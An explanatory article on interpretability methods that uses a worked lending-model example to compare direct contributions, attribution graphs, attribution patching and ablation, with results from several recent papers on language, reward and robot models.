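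### Two inputs that usually agree

Rarity and correlation can also occur together. Suppose a lender has 1,000 past loans and two binary inputs, A and B, that agree in 980 of them. Ten borrowers have only A and ten have only B. If the lender fits a model with just these two inputs by ordinary least squares, then

weight of A − weight of B = average outcome of the ten with only A − average outcome of the ten with only B

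The other 980 loans help determine the sum of the weights but have no effect on how the model splits it. If a recording error changes one of the 20 outcomes by 5, the difference between the weights changes by 0.5.

The 98% agreement doesn't show how common the inputs are. The table compares three possibilities, assuming the outcome's unexplained variation has a standard deviation of 1.

| Loans with A (and with B) | Loans with both | Correlation | Variance inflation factor | Standard error of each weight | Standard error of the difference | Standard error of the sum |
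|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 490 | 0.96 | 12.8 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.89 | 4.8 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.32 | 1.1 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

The variance inflation factor would be too low to cause concern in the last row, although the weights there are the least certain. It measures only how much correlation adds to the uncertainty, and most of the uncertainty in that row comes from rarity. Counting the loans in which the inputs differ is easy and more informative.

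If both true weights are 1, estimates of 1.4 and 0.6 would be unsurprising in any of the three rows. An applicant with both inputs would see shares of 70% and 30% instead of 50% each. Adding the two contributions helps a lot when the inputs are common, but much less when they are rare, because the sum is then uncertain too.

In a logistic model, the 20 loans can also cause separation. If everyone with only A defaulted and everyone with only B repaid, the model could keep improving its fit by raising A's weight and lowering B's by the same amount, without changing the other 980 predictions. The software might stop at weights of 12 and −10. An applicant with both inputs would then have two large contributions that nearly cancel, and their total of 2 could still be accurate. For an applicant with only A, the contribution of 12 would depend on the outcomes of 20 past loans and on when the software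 stopped.

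## Do contributions inside neural networks match what happens when a part is removed?

In the lender's formula, deleting a term changes the score by exactly that term's contribution. This is an example of *ablation*, in which researchers remove or reset one part of a model and measure how the output changes. A neural network is not linear as a whole, so its contributions and ablation effects can differ. But its last step is usually a weighted sum, and many inner steps become weighted sums if we hold their nonlinear parts fixed.

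Another option is to design the network so that it behaves almost linearly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed networks whose weights depend on the case:

prediction = w₁(x) × h₁(x) + … + wₖ(x) × hₖ(x)

Here each h is an input or a concept the network has learned, and a second part of the network computes the weights. If the weights were unrestricted, the network would be no easier to interpret than any other. Training therefore penalises weights that don't match the output's slopes, which makes the network behave like a linear model for small changes. In a test on handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.1% without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest one.

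Setting one of these weights to zero removes exactly one contribution, but changing an input can have a different effect. Suppose the lender's weight on late payments becomes 1.0 − 0.05 × years in job. For the example applicant, who has four years in the job, the weight is still 0.8, so all the contributions are the same as before. Deleting the years-in-job term raises the score from 1.0 to 3.0. But someone with the same record on their first day in a new job would score 4.0, because each late payment would add 1.0 instead of 0.8.

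### Splitting a language model's score

Most language models are *transformers*. As a transformer processes a text, it keeps a list of numbers for each position, called the *residual stream*, and each component adds numbers to that list. At the end, the network rescales the totals and computes a weighted sum of them for every word in its vocabulary. Each sum is that word's score, or *logit*, and the word with the highest score is the model's top prediction for the next word.

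Because the stream is a sum, each word's score splits into one term per component:

component's term = (component's output · word's weights) / scale

The dot means to multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add the results. A single unit's output is its activation times a fixed list of numbers, so its term is again value times weight. This method is called *direct logit attribution*.

The scale depends on the stream, so the terms add up only if researchers fix the scale at its value in that case, as *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) does. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, the scale is the stream's length (the square root of the sum of their squares), and the word's weights are 1 and 0. Components A, B and C bring the stream to (4, 3), so the scale is 5 and the word's score is 4/5 = 0.8.

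| Component | Output | Term in the score | Score without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 0.6 | 0.32 | −0.48 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.71 | −0.09 |
| C | (0, 3) | 0 | 1.00 | +0.20 |

Component C contributes nothing to the score, but removing it raises the score because the network then divides by 4 instead of 5. If the scale were held at 5, removing any component would lower the score by exactly that component's term.

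Oskin ran into this problem in real models. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the ratio of actual to predicted effects was negative when measured in raw scores. Oskin therefore measures the gap between the predicted word's score and that of its nearest rival, which cancels any shift common to all words. A change of scale still changes the size of the gap, but not which word is ahead.

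Contributions to a layer's output are another matter, because that output is a list of numbers and not a single score. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, measure how far each unit's output points in the same direction as the layer's total:

unit's share = (unit's output · layer's output) / (layer's output · layer's output)

These shares add up to 100% and can be negative. If A, B and C were units in one layer, their shares would be 48%, 16% and 36%. C would contribute over a third of the layer's output but nothing to this word's score, so a unit's share of its layer's output doesn't measure its share of the prediction.

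### A reward model's score

A *reward model* scores a chatbot's answers so that developers can train the chatbot to give better ones. It produces one number instead of a score for every word, which makes the split simpler:

reward = intercept + starting text's term + sum of the components' terms

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) applied this to two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. That makes 64 components per model.

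In every category of question, the last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 answer pairs. To test whether such components also mattered in ablation, Nadaf used *activation patching*, which replaces a component's activity on the better answer with its activity on the worse one and measures how much the reward changes. Nadaf then compared the rankings by contribution and by patching effect using a *Spearman correlation*, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

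| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.027 |

In Skywork, the components with the largest contributions tended to have slightly smaller patching effects, while in ArmoRM contributions and patching effects were almost unrelated. In the helpfulness test on Skywork, the last three feed-forward blocks had the largest contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, but patching them had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first two feed-forward blocks, at 30.31 and 11.53, and the first attention block, at 6.09.

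Part of the reason is that a component's term covers only its direct effect on the reward. The first block's output also feeds every later component, and these indirect effects appear in those components' terms. Nadaf adds that late blocks are redundant, since other paths can compensate for them. That can't explain the result for the last block, because only the final rescaling and the weighted sum come after it. A difference in baseline might explain it. If the last block adds 5.6 to the reward of both answers, its contribution is 5.6 when measured from zero, but swapping one answer's activity in that block for the other's doesn't change the reward.

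The patching effects are also hard to interpret. The two answers in a helpfulness pair differed by 6.4 on average, so a change of 30 is far more than one would expect from making the better answer look like the worse one. The swap probably gave the later layers a mixture of two texts that they couldn't process normally. Nadaf also used only one pair of answers for each of the six correlations, so the exact values are unreliable. The experiment shows that a large direct contribution does not guarantee a large ablation effect, but not that the two are usually unrelated.

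### How attribution graphs rank features

Measuring indirect effects requires following contributions through the network. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do this with *attribution graphs* in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They first train a substitute for the network's feed-forward blocks. Like a sparse autoencoder, the substitute uses features, most of which are zero in any one case. Many features have a meaning people can recognise, such as "say a sport".

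The researchers' best substitute for their 18-layer research model predicted the same next word as the original in only about half of the test cases. For each text they study, they therefore add the substitute's errors back in as fixed numbers. They also hold fixed the scales and the attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others. The adjusted substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that text, and the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features.

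Each of those contributions is an *edge* in the graph:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

To see how the ranking works, suppose the lender replaces its formula with a small network, whose parts we all treat as ordinary features. One inner feature, "in arrears", raises the risk score, and another, "long history", lowers it. Late payments feed both, because people with a long history have had more time to pay late.

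| Target | Incoming edges | Total |
|---|---|---|
| In arrears | Late payments +8, prior default +1 | 9 |
| Long history | Late payments +7, years in job +2 | 9 |
| Risk score | In arrears +9, long history −9, prior default +2 | 2 |

Next, the method drops the signs and scales the edges into each target so that they sum to 1. The edges into the risk score become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. These are the absolute shares used for single predictions, calculated here for every node of the graph. Unlike the signed shares in basic relevance propagation, they can't become very large when contributions nearly cancel.

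A feature's *influence* on the output is the sum over all the paths that lead there, where the strength of a path is the product of its scaled edges. Late payments reach the risk score by two paths, through "in arrears" and through "long history":

influence of late payments = (8/9 × 0.45) + (7/9 × 0.45) = 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75

In a large graph, listing every path would take too long, but matrix algebra gives the same result. If A is the table of scaled edges, then A² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on:

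total influence = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. If the graph includes several possible next words, the method averages a feature's influence on them, weighted by each word's probability.

Finally, the method ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. It then prunes the remaining edges in a similar way, using a 98% threshold. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the graphs readable. In one example, raising the node threshold from 80% to 95% increased the number of nodes from 55 to 236. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for making these graphs, uses 80% and 98% by default, so many published graphs probably depend on the same choice.

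### What dropping the signs loses

The lender's small network shows how misleading the ranking can be:

| | Influence | Change in the score if removed |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 75% | −1 |
| Prior default | 15% | −3 |
| Years in job | 10% | +2 |

Late payments have by far the most influence but the smallest effect. They add 8 to the score through "in arrears" and subtract 7 through "long history", a net effect of 1, but the method counts both paths as support. The pruning step would then keep late payments and the two inner features, which together hold 87% of the total influence of all five nodes. It would discard the prior default, even though removing it has the largest effect.

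The edges that survive pruning keep their signs, so a reader of the graph could see that "long history" lowers the risk, but they wouldn't see the prior default. Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative edges to zero instead of dropping their signs. In this example, that would raise the prior default's influence to 27% but reduce the influence of years in job to zero, even though removing years in job changes the score by 2.

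Multiplying the original weights along each path and keeping the signs would correctly give +1, +3 and −2 here, which add up to the score of 2. But a feature whose paths cancel would then disappear from the graph, even though it may be an important part of how the network works. That is some reason to keep such a feature in a graph meant to show the mechanism, but its influence shouldn't be read as its effect on the output.

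Real networks show a similar problem. When Oskin removed the 16 components with the largest signed contributions to a predicted word, that word's score fell by 5.1 times the average change in the other words' scores. When Oskin ranked components by absolute size instead, the ratio was 2.9. That ranking includes components that push strongly against the predicted word, and removing those can raise its score.

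### Testing the graphs

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs on 20 texts by removing each feature in turn and recording how the later features changed. A feature's influence on another in the graph had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the size of the actual effect. Few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or the reverse. In a separate test of effects on the model's output, influence along all paths predicted the result best, followed by direct edges alone and then activation. This supports the idea that direct contributions leave out much of a feature's effect.

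The 0.72 comes from a fairly favourable test, however, because the researchers held attention patterns fixed during the experiments, as they do in the graphs. They point out that a direct connection between two features is then almost certain to pass, since the experiment measures the same fixed weights that the graph was built from. The test is therefore informative mainly about whether the graph gets the knock-on effects right. The comparison also leaves out the signs of the effects, and it concerns effects on other features, so it doesn't show that a feature with 20% of the influence accounts for 20% of a prediction.

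A broader test was less encouraging. The researchers disturbed the original network and its substitute in the same way and compared the resulting changes one layer later. The changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the differences grew with each later layer. Setting a feature to zero was often not enough to change the model's output, so the researchers had to set it to a negative multiple of its original value.

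Some newer tests have found better agreement, at least for strong connections. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) averages features over whole turns of a conversation. Using 300 conversations, it compared the 40 strongest edges in each graph with the effects of intervening on the features. The signs matched almost 100% of the time on average and at least 95% of the time in every graph. Strong edges are the most likely to pass such a test, so the result provides little evidence about weaker ones.

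*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) traces the weights for the predicted word backwards through the network, including an approximation of how attention is distributed across the text. The paper compares this method with activation patching on all 1,024 attention heads (the separate units within attention blocks) of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model had to complete sentences with the right person's name.

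The ordinary correlation was 0.80, but the Spearman correlation was only 0.39. About 900 of the heads had almost no effect, so their order was mostly noise. Among the heads that did have an effect, the Spearman correlation was 0.905 and every sign matched. The rank correlation over all components can therefore be low even when the two methods agree well about the important ones. This does not explain the mismatch in Nadaf's helpfulness test, where the two methods ranked different components at the top.

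### When slopes mislead

Activation patching is slow because it requires running the network again for every component. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from the network's slopes:

estimated effect = slope × (activation on one input − activation on the other)

The estimate multiplies the slope by the distance from a baseline, just as a contribution in a linear model multiplies the weight by that distance. In a linear model, the estimate would be exact. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) tested it on two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The study changed the instructions, for example by replacing "left" with "right", and compared the estimates with the results of activation patching.

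| Robot model | Correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

The estimate worked very well for one model but was useless for the other, although both are built from transformers. In π0.5, it was too small for most layers. When the researchers reversed directions in the instructions, the estimate for several layers was close to zero or slightly positive, while the actual effect was strongly negative. Leaving out those instructions raised the Spearman correlation to 0.251 but hardly changed the ordinary correlation, so they accounted for only part of the mismatch.

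The lender's probabilities show how a slope can be so wrong. The applicant with ten late payments has a score of 5.0 and a default probability of 99.3%. The logistic curve is almost flat there, with a slope of about 0.7 percentage points per unit of score. Removing the late payments lowers the score by 8.0, which at that slope would lower the probability by about 5 points. The actual drop is 95 points, to 4.7%, because the curve becomes much steeper along the way. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect a similar threshold or saturation effect in π0.5. They also note that the error can build up in early layers, whose effects pass through many nonlinear steps before reaching the output.

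These results are compatible with the 0.72 for attribution graphs. Both the graphs and the experiments that tested them held many of the nonlinear parts fixed, while the robot study let the rest of the network respond. But the results do show that a linear estimate that works in one network may not work in another.

### What fixed attention hides

Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". A language model can predict "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word that follows it. Ameisen and colleagues found that their graph for such a text showed that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, because the graph takes attention as given.

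Removing the earlier "Aunt" could therefore have a large effect in the real network, where attention might no longer find the name, but little or none in the graph. An experiment that also holds attention fixed would not reveal this difference. The researchers had the same problem with multiple-choice questions. The graph showed the model copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified that option as correct. They describe their graphs as essentially useless in such cases.

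The graphs also leave out inactive features, since an activation of zero makes every outgoing edge zero. In one of Anthropic's models, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph for that question doesn't show them. The researchers found them by comparing that question with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

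### Backups and self-repair

Ablation can be misleading too. Suppose the lender checks bureau A for a prior default and looks at bureau B only if A has nothing on file. The applicant in the running example has a default at both.

| Records removed | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| A only | 0 |
| B only | 0 |
| A and B | −2.0 |

Removing one record at a time suggests that neither matters. The contributions are closer to the truth because they assign the whole 2.0 to A's record. But they assign nothing to B's record, which would take over if A's were missing.

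Language models contain similar backups. To find them, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, remove the main components and then measure how much the effect of removing each remaining component grows. In the lender's example, the effect of removing B's record grows from 0 to 2.0 once A's is gone. The researchers tested the method on a small version of GPT-2, using a name-completion task for which earlier work had identified the backup attention heads. The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

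Components that aren't dedicated backups can also compensate for a removal, a process known as *self-repair*. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest contributions, the predicted word's score fell by only 42%, 50% and 47% of the sum of those contributions. The remaining components made up for the rest. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that self-repair can make ablation underestimate a component's importance and misrepresent what it did. A small ablation effect therefore does not prove that a contribution was wrong.

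The contributions still identified components that mattered. Removing the top 128 in Oskin's model changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 at random changed at most 5%. This is much better than Nadaf's result, perhaps because Oskin kept the contributions' signs and removed many components together, which left fewer to compensate.

The effect of an ablation also depends on what replaces the missing activity. Researchers use zero, the component's average, or its activity on a different text, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats these as different doses of the same intervention. In a linear model, choosing a replacement is the same as choosing a baseline, so a comparison of contributions with ablation effects should use the same baseline for both. For the top components in Oskin's model, the three replacements gave similar results, with the share of changed predictions differing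 by at most seven percentage points.

Removing components shows which ones a prediction needs, but not which ones are enough to produce it. To find out which are enough, Oskin kept a few components at the position where the model makes its prediction and set all the others there to zero. A search found sets, typically of eight components, that still produced the same word. The eight components with the largest contributions did so only 7% of the time, because many of them depended on components that had been set to zero. When Oskin repeated the search from a different starting point, about a fifth of the new sets shared no components with the originals.
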